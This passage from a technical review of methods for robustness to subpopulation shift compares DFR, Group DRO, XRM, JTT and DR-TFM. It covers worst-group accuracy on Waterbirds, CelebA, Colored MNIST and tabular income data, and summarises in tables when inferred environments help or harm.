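Once such a set exists, discovery seems to add little on the standard benchmarks. DFR averages 83.8% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, while XRM with Group DRO averages 83.1%. Similarly, in ProME's ablations, large differences between its ways of inferring environments almost disappeared after refitting. Discovery is more useful when there are no group labels, or when the labels describe the wrong groups. In the 2026 comparison, DFR scored 75.8% on CheXpert with no group knowledge but only 63.9% when race was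 the known attribute and the evaluation covered combinations of race and gender. The second figure varied by more than ten points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Refitting also can't supply features the network never learned. On Colored MNIST, Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 59.8% for a version of DFR fitted to training data and 73.1% for Group DRO, which trains the whole network. MARLA has the same limitation because it leaves the features unchanged.

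### Shifts inside a minority group

Using worst-group accuracy assumes that each group is uniform. Jo and colleagues built three tests of this assumption. Their hierarchical uncertainty sets also allow the distribution within each group to change.

- In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training images and all wear glasses in the test images.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing.
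- In Colored MNIST, the images of the smallest group appear upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original data and after the shift. All the methods received the true group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% → 59.8% | 90.6% → 91.7% | 73.1% → 65.9% |
| DFR, fitted to training data | 80.7% → 50.3% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 59.8% → 28.0% |
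| Hierarchical DRO | 90.4% → 72.1% | 90.8% → 93.7% | 73.6% → 71.8% |

On CelebA, a shift involving glasses lowered Group DRO's score by nearly 30 points and the hierarchical method's by 18. Jo and colleagues did not test any group-inference method on the shifted data. However, Group DRO already had the labels for the four groups, so inferring those same groups more accurately would not have prevented its drop.

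The apparent improvement on Waterbirds comes from errors in the dataset. Three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds, and the shifted version leaves them out of the smallest test group. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original split, 3.5 points more than before. Many published methods differ by less than this on Waterbirds, so their ranking may depend partly on how they handle mislabelled birds.

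### Tabular data

In tabular data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes along with the group proportions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the WhyShift benchmark in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* and found that changes in this relation, $P(Y\mid X)$, were the most common kind of shift in the tabular datasets they examined. They argue that researchers should identify the kind of shift before choosing a remedy.

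*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests inferred groups on more recent models. A *tabular foundation model* is a network pre-trained on many tables, often synthetic, that predicts a new row's label by comparing the row with labelled rows from the user's data. The paper's method, DR-TFM, clusters the model's internal features within each class, as GEORGE does, and uses the clusters as groups for Group DRO. It updates only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of those in TabPFN, the study's main model. These parameters control how much attention the model gives each labelled row when predicting a new one.

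The evaluation pairs each label with a binary attribute to form four groups, then averages the worst group's accuracy over several attributes. On five standard datasets, this average was 47.9% for TabPFN and 72.6% after DR-TFM. For ordinary neural networks, it was 44.7% with ERM, 38.8% with EIIL and 62.9% with GEORGE. The EIIL figure comes from another paper, so its tuning may have differed. Some of the gains from clustering may come from balancing the classes, because each cluster contains only one class and the evaluation groups depend on the label.

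Income data from three US states gave a more mixed result.

| Training state | Test state | TabPFN | With DR-TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Michigan | Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |

The inferred groups helped whenever the training data came from Arizona or Michigan, but hurt whenever the data came from Massachusetts, where TabPFN already treated the groups more equally. This is possibly because the Massachusetts data had less imbalance to correct, so extra weight on imperfect clusters mostly added error. A user could check the imbalance before applying the method, but only with labels for the relevant groups.

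### When inferred environments helped

The next table gives worst-group accuracy under different conditions, unless another measure is listed. The starting figure is for ERM or the unadapted model. The two HRM rows come from Lin and colleagues.

| Condition | Method and data | Result | HRM tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature is easier to learn | XRM, Colored MNIST | Helped: test accuracy 37% → 71% | No |
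| Group labels are available for choosing settings | JTT, CelebA | Helped: 47.2% → 81.1% | No |
| The worst group is far behind | DR-TFM, Arizona incomes | Helped: 59.9% → 70.4% | No |
| Relations may change with a house's age | HRM, house prices | Helped: worst squared error 0.670 → 0.572 | Yes |
| ERM gets equally thorough tuning with group labels | JTT, average of four datasets | Little difference: 73.5% → 74.1% | No |
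| Labelled groups are available for refitting the last layer | Variants of ProME, Waterbirds | Little difference: all within 1.3 points | No |
| The invariant feature is easier to learn | XRM, Colored MNIST with colour as the signal | Harmed: test accuracy 85% → 57% | No |
| No group labels are available for choosing settings | JTT, CelebA | Harmed: 54.3% → 48.3% | No |
| The worst group already does well | JTT, GRACE | Harmed: 93.3% → 67.2% | No |
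| A spurious relation changes halfway through the data | HRM, simulated classification | Failed: about 50% accuracy in every test | Yes |
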